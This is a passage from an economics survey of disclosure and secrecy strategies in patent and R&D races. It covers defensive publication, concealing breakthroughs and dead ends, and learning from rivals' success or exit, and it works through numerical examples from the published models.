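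In 2000, American law made blocking harder still. The patent went to whoever had first conceived the invention, and an inventor who had done so before a rival published still had a year to apply. Since 2013 the United States, like most other countries, has given the patent to the first inventor to file, so a rival's publication immediately counts against a leader that has neither filed nor published. A follower with partial results can therefore do more damage than before by making the leader's next step look obvious. But a follower with the complete invention would file for the patent itself.

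A follower may also profit by threatening to publish. It could show the leader a finished article and offer to withhold it in return for a cheap licence. Parchomovsky doubted that leaders would agree, because a leader that paid one competitor would soon face threats from others and could not tell which were real. Lichtman and colleagues thought such deals more plausible, since a follower that was going to publish anyway loses nothing by showing the article first. The follower would still have to convince the leader that it would publish if refused, and a follower with a good chance of winning the race would not publish.

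A better reason for a follower to publish is to gain time. In Bar (2006), *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. The publication sets both firms back, but it gives the follower, which was about to lose, a chance to catch up. Patient firms publish more readily than impatient ones, and so do firms whose research has a better chance of succeeding. Bar also found that firms use publication as a substitute for investment, so a follower may respond to a rival's lead by publishing instead of investing more.

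Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, pointed out that a leader may want a longer race too. Each publication raises the standard an invention must meet, and the extra research makes the race more expensive for everyone. A follower with a poor chance of winning may then decide it is not worth trying hard.

Lichtman and colleagues gave two numerical examples of a leader that gains from publishing. Each firm has to spend 35 to stay in the race. In both examples the publication makes the patent less valuable and gives the follower some help:

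| | Patent value | Leader's chance of winning | Follower's chance of winning | Follower's expected payoff if it stays | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, before publication | 100 | 60% | 40% | 5 | 25 |
| Example 1, after publication | 70 | 55% | 45% | −3.5, so it quits | 35 |
| Example 2, before publication | 100 | 80% | 20%, but it believes 60% | −15, but it believes 25 | 45 |
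| Example 2, after publication | 85 | 70% | 30% | −9.5, so it quits | 50 |

The chances of winning assume that both firms stay in the race. If the follower quits, the leader is certain to win. In the first example, the follower quits because the prize has become too small, even though the follower's chance of winning has improved. In the second, the follower would have quit earlier if it had known how far behind it was.

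Publishing helps the leader only if the follower leaves the race. If publication in the first example had lowered the patent's value to 80 instead of 70, the follower would have expected 36, more than its cost of 35, and would have stayed. The leader's payoff would then have fallen from 25 to 9. To use publication this way, a leader has to know its rival's costs and chances fairly well, and in a secretive race it usually doesn't.

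It would be safer to display a result without revealing anything that helps the rival or counts as prior art. Lichtman and colleagues cite an 1877 United States Supreme Court case in which an inventor had tested a new type of pavement on a major Boston avenue for six years. The court accepted this as an experiment, so the inventor kept the patent, even though every competitor could see that the pavement worked. But an inventor who sold metal treated by a secret process could lose the right to patent that process, even though buyers could learn nothing about it from the metal.

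Companies publish to block patents. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, which covered most industrial firms in Germany's DAX 30 share index, among others, and found that 70% of the companies used such publications, for up to a third of their inventions. Baker and colleagues present evidence that IBM publishes for the racing reasons they describe. The German figures do not show how often a company wanted to slow a competitor and how often it only wanted to remain free to use an invention it did not think worth patenting.

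### Do disclosures keep rivals away?

Glaeser and Landsman describe how Henry Ford revealed his moving assembly line, which cut the time needed to build Model T components by almost 90%. Once he was satisfied that mass production was working, he welcomed journalists and let competitors study his methods. Glaeser and Landsman believe he did this at least partly to show competitors how large his cost advantage was. More than ten years later, the closest competitor's price was still almost 30% higher than Ford's.

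To test this idea more widely, they studied 206,636 successful patent applications that listed companies filed in the United States between late 2000 and the end of 2006. A published application describes the invention in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Applicants could have kept their applications secret for an average of 949 days, but the patent office published them after an average of 446 days. Firms in more competitive industries published sooner. In industries one standard deviation more concentrated than average, publication came about three months later.

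Disclosure might cause competition rather than the reverse, so Glaeser and Landsman also used changes in import tariffs, which alter foreign competition for reasons largely unrelated to any one firm's patents. Firms published sooner after tariff cuts and later after tariff increases, by similar proportions. Their behaviour had not begun to change before the tariffs did. In earlier research by others, companies issued fewer earnings forecasts because tariff changes had increased competition, so competition does not always make companies more open.

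These results show when firms disclose, but not whether disclosure deters rivals. To test that, Glaeser and Landsman compared the product descriptions in companies' annual reports three years after a patent. Rivals' products should have become less similar to the patent holder's if the rivals kept away, and more similar if they bought licences. They became less similar, but only slightly. Similarity was at most 1% lower when an application had been public for twice as long before the patent was granted, and the result was only just statistically significant.

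Some firms may have published early by default, without deciding to disclose. American law requires the patent office to publish an application after 18 months unless the applicant states that it is not seeking protection abroad. Glaeser and Landsman treat the date of the patent decision as the deadline for every applicant that did not file abroad, so they count a firm that never asked for secrecy as having disclosed early.

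Firms may also publish early to persuade investors. In the same data, firms that relied more on outside finance published sooner, while firms with more large shareholders, whom managers can inform privately, published later. The link between competition and early publication was strongest in firms whose earnings were hard for analysts to forecast. Glaeser and Landsman conclude that such firms have few other ways to convince competitors of their strength, but these firms also have few other ways to convince investors. The business school IESE describes research by Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim on companies that publish in scientific journals to attract investors. Such publishing matters especially in fields like biotechnology, where a company may have no profits until its product is on the market.

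A newer study, Angenendt and Ganglmair's *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025), looks at when announcements that reveal much less would discourage a follower from starting its own research. In the United States, a company can issue a press release about a patent application while the application is still secret. In the model, the announcement warns the follower that it may infringe the leader's patent, but also suggests that the follower's own research could succeed. If the two firms' projects are not very similar, the infringement risk matters more and the follower stays out. If they are very similar, the leader's success improves the follower's chances so much that an announcement would encourage the follower, so the leader keeps quiet.

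The announcement also affects how the firms compete in the market before the follower finishes its research. A follower that learns its rival now has lower costs may produce less, which helps the leader, or cut its prices, which hurts the leader. Angenendt and Ganglmair therefore expected the most announcements where firms respond to a stronger rival by producing less and where their research is not very similar. American companies' press releases fitted this pattern, but they don't show how competitors responded to the announcements.

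Angenendt and Ganglmair argue that start-up funding cannot explain all such announcements, citing two established companies, ProPhotonix and PyroGenesis. But the headline of PyroGenesis's release also advertised a video on a service called InvestmentPitch, so competitors were probably not its only intended readers.

Rivals seem to react differently in different industries. Glaeser and Landsman cite a study by James (2014) in which pharmaceutical companies' public disclosures about their research were associated with less patenting by competitors, while disclosures by communications equipment companies were associated with more. The models would predict roughly this pattern if drug projects are slow and costly and a patent on one compound is hard to get around, while communications engineers can more easily build on what a competitor has shown to work.

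## Keeping a useful breakthrough secret

Some breakthroughs are tools for further research. A laboratory that learns how to protect messenger RNA in the bloodstream can design vaccines faster, and so could a rival that learned the method. The owner of a tool therefore gives away more by disclosing it than a firm in Kocourek's race does, but it can also patent the tool and charge the rival for a licence.

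Economists have usually explained secrecy by the risk of copying. Anton and Yao argue that firms keep their more significant inventions more secret because disclosure makes imitation easier and patents often give limited protection. This secrecy harms society because other firms cannot learn from the invention. In the model in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018), publishing patents makes spillovers more common and larger.

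A patent that rivals could not work around would remove this reason for secrecy. However, in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) showed that firms may hide a tool even with such a patent, because a rival that knows about the tool makes better decisions.

### Two routes to the same product

In Kim and Poggi's model, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to succeed wins a fixed prize $\Pi$. Each firm has a fixed amount of staff and equipment and pays $c$ per unit of time until the race ends. It can develop the product with an old technology, at a hazard rate of $\lambda_L$, or search for a new technology, which it finds at rate $\mu$ and which then lets it develop the product at the higher rate $\lambda_H$. It can also divide its staff and equipment between the two. They have in mind the Covid-19 vaccines, which some companies developed with viral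 vectors, an existing method, and others with messenger RNA, which nobody had yet put to practical use.

Suppose the yearly rates are $\lambda_L = 1$, $\mu = 2$ and $\lambda_H = 5$. Developing with the old technology takes 12 months on average. Finding the new one takes 6 months and developing with it takes another 2.4, so the new route is 3.6 months shorter on average. But it requires two successes instead of one, which makes a very quick result less likely. A firm that expects the race to end soon may therefore do better with the old technology.

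To see how soon, suppose the rival will win at a constant rate $\lambda$. A firm that uses the old technology beats it with probability $\lambda_L/(\lambda_L+\lambda)$. A firm that searches has to find the new technology first and then finish, which it manages with probability $\mu/(\mu+\lambda) \times \lambda_H/(\lambda_H+\lambda)$. The two probabilities are equal when $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda^* = \mu\lambda_H\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_L}-\frac{1}{\mu}-\frac{1}{\lambda_H}\right).$$

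The bracket is the average time that the new route saves, here 0.3 years, so $\lambda^*$ is 3. At that rate, the firm has a 25% chance of winning by either route, and the expected costs are also equal. The firm should search if its rival is slower than this and use the old technology if its rival is faster. A rival that already has the new technology wins at rate 5, so the firm's chance of winning is 1 in 6 with the old technology and 1 in 7 if it searches.

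Kim and Poggi proved that when progress is public and nobody can patent the new technology, there is exactly one equilibrium in which firms respond only to who has the technology. If $\lambda^*$ is above $\lambda_H$, each firm searches until it succeeds, even if its rival succeeds first. If $\lambda^*$ is below $\lambda_L$, both firms use the old technology from the start. If $\lambda^*$ is between the two thresholds, both search until one succeeds, and the other then switches to the old technology.

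A firm that cannot see its rival's progress has to estimate it, so it cannot fall back in this way. While both firms search, the probability $p$ that the rival has the new technology follows the same kind of rule as in the earlier races, $\dot p = (1-p)(\mu - \lambda_H p)$. With the rates above, $p$ rises towards a limit of 0.4. The rival's expected rate of winning is then at most 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is below $\lambda^*$, so the firm keeps searching even if the rival has already found the technology.

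The table shows what firms do if the search is easier or harder, with $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_H$ unchanged:

| Average time to find the new technology | $\lambda^*$ | Public progress | Private progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4.8 months | Above 5 | Search until successful | Search until successful |
| 4.8 to 7.2 months | 1.67 to 5 | Search, but fall back if the rival succeeds | Search until successful |
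| 7.2 to 8 months | 1 to 1.67 | Search, but fall back if the rival succeeds | Search for a while, then divide resources |
| 8 to 9.6 months | Below 1 | Use the old technology throughout | Use the old technology throughout |

For example, if the search for the new technology takes 7.5 months on average, firms that cannot see each other's progress search at full strength for 3.5 months. By then each thinks there is a 23% chance that its rival has the new technology, and it starts putting a third of its resources into the old one.

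Hiding progress by itself delays the product only slightly. With the original rates, the product arrives after 5.0 months on average if progress is public and after 5.1 if it is private. If the firm that found the new technology shared it at once, the product would arrive after 4.2 months.

### Why a patent holder loses by disclosing

Now suppose the firms can patent the new technology. A patent holder makes one licence offer, which its rival can accept or refuse. If the rival accepts, both firms have the new technology and an even chance of winning, and each can expect $(\lambda_H\Pi - c)/2\lambda_H$ before the fee. If it refuses, it has to compete with the old technology and can expect $(\lambda_L\Pi - c)/(\lambda_H+\lambda_L)$. The patent holder sets the fee equal to the difference, which is

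$$l^* = \frac{\lambda_H-\lambda_L}{\lambda_H+\lambda_L}\cdot\frac{\lambda_H\Pi + c}{2\lambda_H}.$$

When progress is public, the first firm to find the technology always patents it and licenses it to its rival. The rival already knows that the technology exists, so patenting it reveals nothing new.

When firms cannot see each other's progress, applying for a patent reveals a breakthrough to rivals. Suppose the prize is 20, each firm pays 1 a year, and A finds the new technology early in the race, before B can have found it. If A patents the technology and licenses it to B, each firm can expect 9.9 before the licence fee. B can expect 3.17 if it refuses the licence, so A charges 6.73 and expects 16.63 in total. If A instead keeps the breakthrough secret and B keeps searching, A can expect 16.97.

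A does better by concealing because B makes worse decisions when it knows less. A licence shortens the race and saves the two firms 0.14 in research costs, all of which A can collect through the fee. But once B learns that A has the technology, it stops searching, and its chance of winning without a licence rises from 1 in 7 to 1 in 6. That is worth 0.48 to B, so A has to lower its fee by 0.48 to get B to accept. In Kocourek's race, by contrast, a follower that hears of the leader's breakthrough cuts its effort, which helps the leader.

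A larger prize makes concealment more attractive. A licence saves the same research costs whatever the size of the prize, but the improvement it makes to B's chance of winning matters more when the prize is larger. A also gains from concealment only if the news would change B's plans, which it would not do if the new technology were so easy to find that B would keep searching anyway.

A firm that hides a technology risks its rival finding and patenting it. Many legal systems have a prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using a technology it had already developed when someone else patented it. Kim and Poggi write $\beta$ for the probability that the defence succeeds. In the example, B would find the technology before A finished the product in 2 out of 7 races. If B then patented it and A had no defence, A would have to pay the licence fee, and concealment would be worth only 15.05. With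 $\beta = 0.95$, concealment would be worth 16.87, more than A could get by disclosing.

Whether firms conceal the technology therefore depends on both the prize and the defence. With the rates used here, firms patent at once if $\beta$ is 0.75 or less, however large the prize. If $\beta$ is 0.95, they do so only when the prize is below 7.3 times what a lone firm would expect to spend using the old technology. Between 7.3 and 11.05 times, Kim and Poggi expect firms to patent some discoveries and hide others. Above 11.05 times, neither firm ever patents. Firms need a larger prize to conceal every discovery because they must then prefer secrecy even late in the race, when a rival may already have the technology and there is less to hide.

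Raising the prize from 7 to 20 in this example delays the product by 26 days on average, or about a fifth. The longer race costs the firms only 0.14 in total, so most of the loss falls on whoever is waiting for the product. Kim and Poggi conclude that competition policy should limit excessive rewards for winning and that a strong prior-use defence can slow innovation.

The advice about prizes depends on firms having fixed resources. When a firm can hire more researchers, as in Kocourek's race, a larger prize also leads to more effort, which could easily make up for a fifth more time. The result does not depend on licensing, though. In a model by Chatterjee, Das and Dong that Kim and Poggi cite, a rival can copy whatever a firm discloses, and high rewards still lead firms to withhold intermediate discoveries.

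The gain from concealment is also small, at 0.34 early in this race and 0.07 late, compared with a prize of 20. A modest benefit from disclosure, such as easier access to investors, could outweigh it. The incentive to patent is probably weakest where a firm can easily prove what it had and when. Kim and Poggi suggest that such proof is easy in manufacturing, which has prototypes and production records, and harder in software and biotechnology.

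### Waiting for the rival to quit

In Song and Zhao's race, where the first stage may be impossible, a firm hides a late success because its rival is about to give up. In their numerical example, the first stage has an 80% chance of being feasible. If it is, a firm solves it at a rate of 1 per unit of time. The reward is 1 for the first stage and 0.2 for the second, and work on the first stage costs 0.8 per unit of time. With these values, firms disclose a success that comes before time 0.103, hide one that comes between 0.103 and 0.294, and quit at 0.294 if they have not succeeded.

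One way to judge whether this secrecy harms society is to look at the probability that anyone solves the first stage before all the firms quit. The two firms search for at most 0.588 units of time in total, compared with 0.693 for a single firm with no competitor or for two firms that can always see each other's results. Secrecy therefore lowers the chance of a solution from 40% to about 36%.

Competition can also slightly raise the chance of a solution. If the cost is 0.2 instead of 0.8, competing firms search for a total of 3.07 units of time and have a 76.3% chance of finding a solution, compared with 3.00 units and 76.0% for a single firm.

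A silent rival may be hiding a solution. If so, the first stage is feasible, but a firm that also solves it can expect only half of the total reward of 1.2. At a success rate of 1, the expected reward from research is then 0.6 per unit of time. If research costs 0.2, the possibility of a hidden success is a reason to continue, because the expected reward exceeds the cost even when the rival is ahead. If research costs 0.8, the same possibility is a reason to stop.

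Song and Zhao count only whether the project succeeds. If society also values finishing sooner, it matters that a rival cannot start on the second stage while a firm hides its solution.

### When disclosure ends the research

Sharing a breakthrough helps in Kim and Poggi's race because both firms can then work faster. They also still have an incentive to continue, since the prize is unclaimed. Secrecy looks better if disclosure weakens the incentive to do the remaining work.

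In *Research Races*, Llambias and Murphy (2026) study two firms that can pursue a radical innovation in two stages or make small improvements to their own products. A firm can patent the first stage separately, which brings in money immediately but lets its rival start on the second. Every patent or product launch has a fixed cost.

Suppose that cost is 0.4, a small improvement is worth 0.5, and the two stages are worth 0.8 and 0.4. Once either firm has patented the first stage, the second earns nothing after costs, while a small improvement earns 0.1 and a firm can keep making new ones, so both firms abandon the radical innovation. But a firm that has kept its first breakthrough secret can patent both stages together, pay the cost once, and earn 0.8, so it has a strong reason to finish.

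Llambias and Murphy propose higher patent fees as a cheap way to discourage firms from patenting half-finished work. But fees also make research less rewarding. When the second stage is valuable enough for firms to continue anyway, keeping fees low and letting firms share early produces the innovation fastest. In the main version of their model, firms can see that a rival has made a breakthrough but not how to reproduce it. Their main conclusions also hold when breakthroughs are hidden.

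Disclosure can weaken incentives even among partners. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021) models firms that share a technology and divide their time between using it and improving it. As the technology gets better, firms give up more by spending time on research, so they all do less of it. Each firm would also prefer that the others do the research.

In the simplest case of Curello's model, a firm earns nothing while it does research, and a small improvement can leave every firm worse off. Suppose five firms share a technology that earns each of them 3 a year when they use it full time. A firm doing only research would take 20 years on average to find an improvement worth another 10 a year to every firm, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. In equilibrium, each firm spends a third of its time on research, and its expected future earnings are worth as much as a steady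 income of 7 a year. If someone unexpectedly finds a minor improvement that raises full-time earnings from 3 to 4, each firm cuts its research to an eighth of its time. The large improvement is then expected later, and the equivalent steady income falls to 6.

A firm with a minor improvement would therefore rather keep it secret and build on it. Curello found an equilibrium in which each firm refines its improvements in secret until one firm's total is large enough to disclose. After that, all research stops. This is wasteful, because nobody benefits from an improvement while it is hidden and several firms may find the same one. The firms still do better than if they had to disclose every improvement immediately, provided there are enough firms and the size of improvements is uncertain enough. These firms are partners with no prize to win, so the result applies more directly to research consortia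 than to races.

### Ideas that improve in secret

Secrecy can also give an idea time to improve. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models a race in which each firm makes a breakthrough at a random time, unseen by its rivals. The firm's invention then becomes more valuable, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first firm to patent ends the race, so a firm that waits gets a better patent but risks pre-emption, meaning that a rival patents first.

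Let $u(t)$ be the value of a patent that a firm files at time $t$ after its breakthrough, and $\ell(t)$ what a loser gets when the winner files at that point. Each firm has $N$ rivals, each of which has its breakthrough at rate $\lambda$. The firm should wait until

$$u'(T) = r\,u(T) + c + N\lambda\,[u(T)-\ell(T)].$$

The left side is what the firm gains by waiting a little longer, and the right side is what it loses through delayed payment, further research spending, and the risk that a rival will file first.

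Suppose an invention can eventually be worth 100 and reaches $100(1-e^{-t})$ after $t$ years. Losers get nothing, research costs are negligible, the discount rate is 10%, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 a year. The firms then behave as follows:

| Number of rivals | Wait before patenting | Value of the invention when patented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 months | 91 |
| 1 | 12 months | 63 |
| 3 | 6 months | 38 |

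If society valued the invention as the firms do, it would want every firm to wait 29 months. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite Alexander Graham Bell, who knew that competitors were working on a telephone and rushed his application to the patent office before he had finished the invention.

Firms can also wait too long to patent, because a firm deciding whether to continue its research ignores what its rivals are spending in the meantime. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect firms to patent too late where research is expensive and success rare, and too early where research is cheap and quick. In their earlier paper, *Preemption Games with Private Information*, the main problem is duplicated spending early in a race and pre-emption later.

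Hopenhayn and Squintani proved that stronger patents can delay disclosure, contrary to what policymakers often assume, because a firm that keeps more of its invention's value also gains more from improving it. In the example with one rival, if research costs 3 a year, a firm that captures half of the invention's value files for a patent after 10.6 months, and a firm that captures all of it files after 11.2. Whether stronger patents delay disclosure in a particular industry depends on how much they add to the value of further improvement, compared with how much they add to the value of winning now.

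To estimate the size of these effects, Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a repeated-race version of the model to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. The best research time was 43% longer than the firms' own choice, and the patented seeds had only 62% of the social value they could have had. Weakening patents until only two of the four firms could make a profit raised social welfare by 46%. Weakening them with all four still in the race raised it by only 5%, so nearly all of the gain came from having fewer competitors. They could not observe how quickly a seed's value grows during research, so they chose the growth rates that best matched the industry's research times and returns. The estimates depend on that choice, although they report that changing the parameters had little effect on the results.

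Scientists face the same decision when they choose whether to publish a result now or strengthen it first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) analyses how long researchers let an idea mature when publication establishes priority. It finds that making researchers better at discovering ideas and making them better at developing ideas have contrasting effects on the quality of research. The patent example with one rival illustrates why. Doubling the rate at which both firms have breakthroughs lowers the value of the patented invention from 63 to 48, because each firm has more reason to hurry. Doubling the speed at which inventions improve raises it from 63 to 77.

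A firm whose idea is still improving hides it at first and discloses it once it matures. In Song and Zhao's race, where the reward is fixed, the order is reversed.

### Smaller rewards for opposite reasons

Kim and Poggi see a case for giving the winner a smaller prize so that firms disclose sooner. Hopenhayn and Squintani also see a case for giving the winner less, through weaker patents, but their aim is for firms to disclose later.

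The two papers' conclusions differ because their models make different assumptions about the work that remains. In Kim and Poggi's race, the new technology is complete when a firm finds it, and a rival could use it immediately. While the firm keeps it secret, the rival keeps searching for something that already exists. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, the idea is unfinished, and patenting it fixes its value and ends the other firms' work on it. Secrecy gives the idea time to grow in value, but a firm may patent too early for fear of a rival.

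A working method that others could use immediately, such as a faster way to run experiments, is closer to Kim and Poggi's case. For half-finished work, whether early disclosure is better for society depends on whether anyone would then complete the work. In Llambias and Murphy's model, firms would complete it when the last stage is profitable enough by itself, and early disclosure is then better.

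## What a rival's success or failure says about the project

When firms doubt that an innovation is feasible, news of a rival's breakthrough can either encourage or discourage them. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) brought the encouragement effect into the theory of research races. Firms in its model do not know how hard the project is, so a rival's success at an intermediate stage may suggest that it is easier than they feared.

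### When a rival's success encourages

Suppose the two drug firms face the prize and costs from Vickers's two-stage race, but the first stage may be impossible. If either firm completes it, both learn that it is feasible, and neither doubts the second stage. Let $p$ be the probability both firms assign to the first stage being feasible. Effort can succeed only if it is, so a firm works at $p$ times the rate it would choose if it were sure, or $0.359p$. (This is exact if the firms can also see each other's effort.) When the rival completes the stage, $p$ jumps to 1 and the firm becomes an ordinary follower, which works at 0.250. The rival's success therefore raises the firm's effort if $p$ is below about 70%, because $0.359p$ is then less than 0.250.

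Every month without a breakthrough lowers $p$. By Bayes' rule it falls at the rate $p(1-p)(e_A+e_B)$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two firms' efforts. If both firms start out 80% sure and the efforts are yearly rates, the same news has these effects at different times:

| Years without a breakthrough | Belief that the stage is feasible | Effort before the news | Follower's effort after the rival's breakthrough |
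|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.179 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.126 | 0.250 |

At the start, the discouragement effect is stronger, and the news cuts the follower's effort by about an eighth. After five years, the encouragement effect is much stronger, and the news doubles the follower's effort. A leader that could choose what to reveal would have reason to announce an early breakthrough and hide a late one, as the firms do in Song and Zhao's race. Choi also offers a possible explanation of innovation shelving, the practice of leaving an invention unused.

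A rival's success encourages a firm less when the firm learns less from it. Suppose a firm thinks a stage is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, or hard, with a rate of 0.1. If its rival succeeds right at the start, the firm should now think the stage is 83% likely to be easy, because such an early success is five times as likely on an easy stage. Its expected hazard rate rises from 0.30 to 0.43. If the firm had already been 90% sure that the stage was easy, the rate would rise only from 0.46 to 0.49.

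### When nobody succeeds

A rival's lack of success is evidence too. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, give a simple rule for a race with a single stage in which each firm either works at a fixed rate or quits for good. Research is worth its cost as long as the probability of feasibility exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{c}{\lambda V},$$

where $c$ is the cost per unit of time, $\lambda$ the hazard rate if the innovation is feasible, and $V$ the value of the patent. With a patent worth 10, a cost of 1 a year and a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, $p^*$ is 40%. A lone firm that starts out 80% sure gives up after 7.2 years without success. Two firms that can see each other give up after 3.6 years, because each counts the other's failure to find anything as well as its own. The total amount of research before they quit is the same.

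Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let firms vary their effort. As time passes without success, firms become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. Adding competitors tends to make each firm work harder at any given level of optimism, but it also changes how fast optimism fades. At a given date, each firm in a crowded race may therefore be working more or less than it would with fewer rivals.

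### Dead ends that firms hide

Besides failing to find something, a firm can discover that an approach will never work. Its rivals would save money if they knew. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, examined why the firm keeps such a discovery secret.

In their model, two firms start on a risky approach that leads either to a valuable product or to a dead end, and each firm finds out which at a random time. A safe project offers a smaller but certain reward, paid only to the first firm to finish it. Successes are public, but neither firm can see what the other is working on. A firm that reaches a dead end moves to the safe project without telling its rival, which keeps working on the risky approach and leaves the safe project uncontested for a while.

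Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with figures based on reports by the American pharmaceutical industry association. Their safe drug is worth \$87 million and costs \$63 million on average to develop, a net gain of \$24 million. By their formulas, the slower firm could expect \$20.8 million from this project if it never had a competitor, but only \$6.6 million if the faster firm competed from the start.

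The firms know that their rivals hide dead ends, so silence makes them suspicious. If $\mu_0$ is the initial probability that the risky approach is good and $\lambda$ the rate at which the rival makes discoveries, a firm that has heard and found nothing by time $t$ puts the probability at

$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0}{1+(1-\mu_0)\lambda t}.$$

In the drug example, the slower firm's estimate falls from 17% to about 6% in three years. The firm then abandons the risky approach, even though its rival may have found nothing either. The faster firm learns less from its slower rival's silence, so it continues until it gets a result.

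Secrecy therefore wastes research on dead ends and also makes a firm leave an approach that might have worked. In the example, firms spend an average of 14.9 years and \$499 million on risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years and \$382 million if they shared their results. Secrecy lowers the two firms' combined value by 12–13%, nearly all of it from repeating dead ends. Akcigit and Liu count only what the firms earn, so this figure omits what patients would lose from a later drug. The numbers come from a simple calibration and only illustrate how large the problem could be.

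The loss is still 12% when the safe project has a net value of only \$1. A firm would lose nothing by reporting a dead end if the safe project were worthless, but with even \$1 at stake, every firm prefers to hide the dead end. Akcigit and Liu designed a scheme in which a firm pays its rival, through a mediator, for reporting a dead end. With \$1 at stake, payments of 50 cents to the slower firm and 20 cents to the faster one are enough to recover the whole \$19.3 million loss. With \$10 million at stake, payments of \$4.7 million and \$1.8 million recover \$22 million.

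Firms would need a way to prove a dead end, such as trial data. They would also need the mediator, because a buyer who has already seen the finding has no reason to pay for it. Akcigit and Liu do not present the scheme as practical, since the right payments depend on details of the model. Funders have used a simpler method to get scientists to share. Under the 1996 Bermuda Principles, biologists who refused to put their human genome data online would get no grant money.

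### What it means that a rival is still in the race

In some industries, firms cannot see each other's results but can see who is still competing. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, studied a race in which each firm starts with some private evidence about how promising the project is and then sees only whether its rival has won or quit. Firms with better evidence stay longer, so a rival that is still competing suggests that the project is promising.

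This can keep both firms in the race too long. Suppose two firms have equally weak evidence, but each thinks the other's must be better because the other is still in the race. When one finally quits, the other learns how weak its rival's evidence was. If the second firm was about to quit anyway, it leaves at once and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

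In one case calculated from their formulas, research costs a quarter of the prize each year. Two firms with the same discouraging evidence would both quit after 1.5 years if they pooled it, but after 2.7 years if each kept its evidence to itself.

The firms make the opposite mistake when their evidence differs greatly. The more pessimistic firm leaves without learning how strong its rival's evidence was, and regrets leaving when the rival carries on. In an earlier version of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) found that this mistake matters more if society is impatient enough. Secrecy then makes total research spending too low, because part of the work is delayed until one firm does it alone.

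Because of the survivor's curse, firms quitting a race together may be a sign that they had private information. If firms with different costs shared all their evidence, the less efficient one would quit first, and the other would almost never follow at the same moment. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computers that government and industry programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and Europe pursued in the 1980s and all abandoned around the beginning of the 1990s. But everyone could see that the few machines these programmes produced had failed commercially, so the teams could have stopped together without having hidden anything from each other.

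### When better information loses the race

Awaya and Krishna found that a firm with better evidence can do worse than its rival. In their race, an established firm and a startup have the same costs, abilities and prize, but the established firm's initial evidence is more accurate. Each firm can see when the other quits.

Suppose the innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible and research is worthwhile only while that chance exceeds 20%. The established firm's evidence is right 80% of the time and the startup's 60% of the time. The equilibrium that Awaya and Krishna describe then works out as follows:

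| Established firm's evidence | Startup's evidence | How often this happens | Chance of feasibility given both | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 28% | 86% | Both compete and quit together |
| Good | Bad | 22% | 73% | Both compete and quit together |
| Bad | Good | 22% | 27% | Only the startup competes |
| Bad | Bad | 28% | 14% | Neither competes |

The startup wins in 20.8% of races and the established firm in 18.8%. The difference comes entirely from the third row. When the established firm has bad evidence, it puts the chance of feasibility at 20% and stays out, because it would lose more by waiting to learn the startup's weak evidence than it would gain from knowing it. The startup loses almost nothing by watching whether the established firm competes, which reveals that firm's evidence. If the startup's own evidence is good, it still puts the chance of feasibility at 27%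 after seeing the established firm stay out, and goes ahead.

Other equilibria may exist, but Awaya and Krishna proved that this is the only one when the established firm's information is much better than the startup's. Each firm still gains from improving its own evidence. The established firm is at a disadvantage only if the startup can see it quit. If exits are hidden, the better-informed firm earns more.

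Firms sometimes leave a race in quick succession. Awaya and Krishna mention a new display technology that looked very promising in about 2006. Sony publicly abandoned it in 2009, and other firms soon did the same.

### Can publishing failures do harm?

Researchers publish their failures far less often than their successes. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, cite a comparison of antidepressant studies that the American drug regulator had used. Of the published studies, 94% had positive results, compared with 51% of all the studies, published and unpublished. Since 2015, the World Health Organization has called for researchers to publish negative and inconclusive results of clinical trials.

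Bobtcheff and her co-authors showed that fierce competition can cancel the benefit of publishing dead ends, despite the apparently strong case for it in Akcigit and Liu's findings. In their model, two firms are considering the same product, which has a 50% chance of being good. Launching it costs 70 and brings in 100 if it is good, but only for the first firm to launch. If it is bad, each firm's tests reveal the flaw at a rate of 0.8 a year. A firm becomes more confident the longer it tests without finding a flaw, and it can expect to break even once the chance that the product is good reaches 70%.

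If both firms publish any flaw they find, they can expect a launch to break even after about 6 months. Waiting longer would make the product safer and the launch more profitable, but the rival would then launch first. Both therefore launch as soon as they expect to break even, and neither expects any profit.

If the firms hide flaws, each learns only from its own tests and needs about 13 months to become 70% sure. After that, a rival that has not launched may have found a flaw, so winning the race becomes bad news, as winning an auction can be. The firms therefore wait longer, but they still launch when they are 70% sure and still expect no profit.

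Whether firms publish or hide flaws, 30% of launched products are bad, and a bad product has a 43% chance of reaching the market. Publishing flaws brings the launch forward without making it safer. If society loses more from a bad product than the firm does, for example because of side effects, it may lose on the average launch and prefer later launches, in which case publication lowers welfare. Publication speeds up the launch more when there are more competitors, and five firms that publish their flaws would launch after about two and a half months.

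In this version, publication does harm only by making losses occur earlier, so it would make no difference if society did not mind when they happen. The firms' tests are also free, so the model leaves out the duplicated spending that makes hidden dead ends costly in Akcigit and Liu's race.

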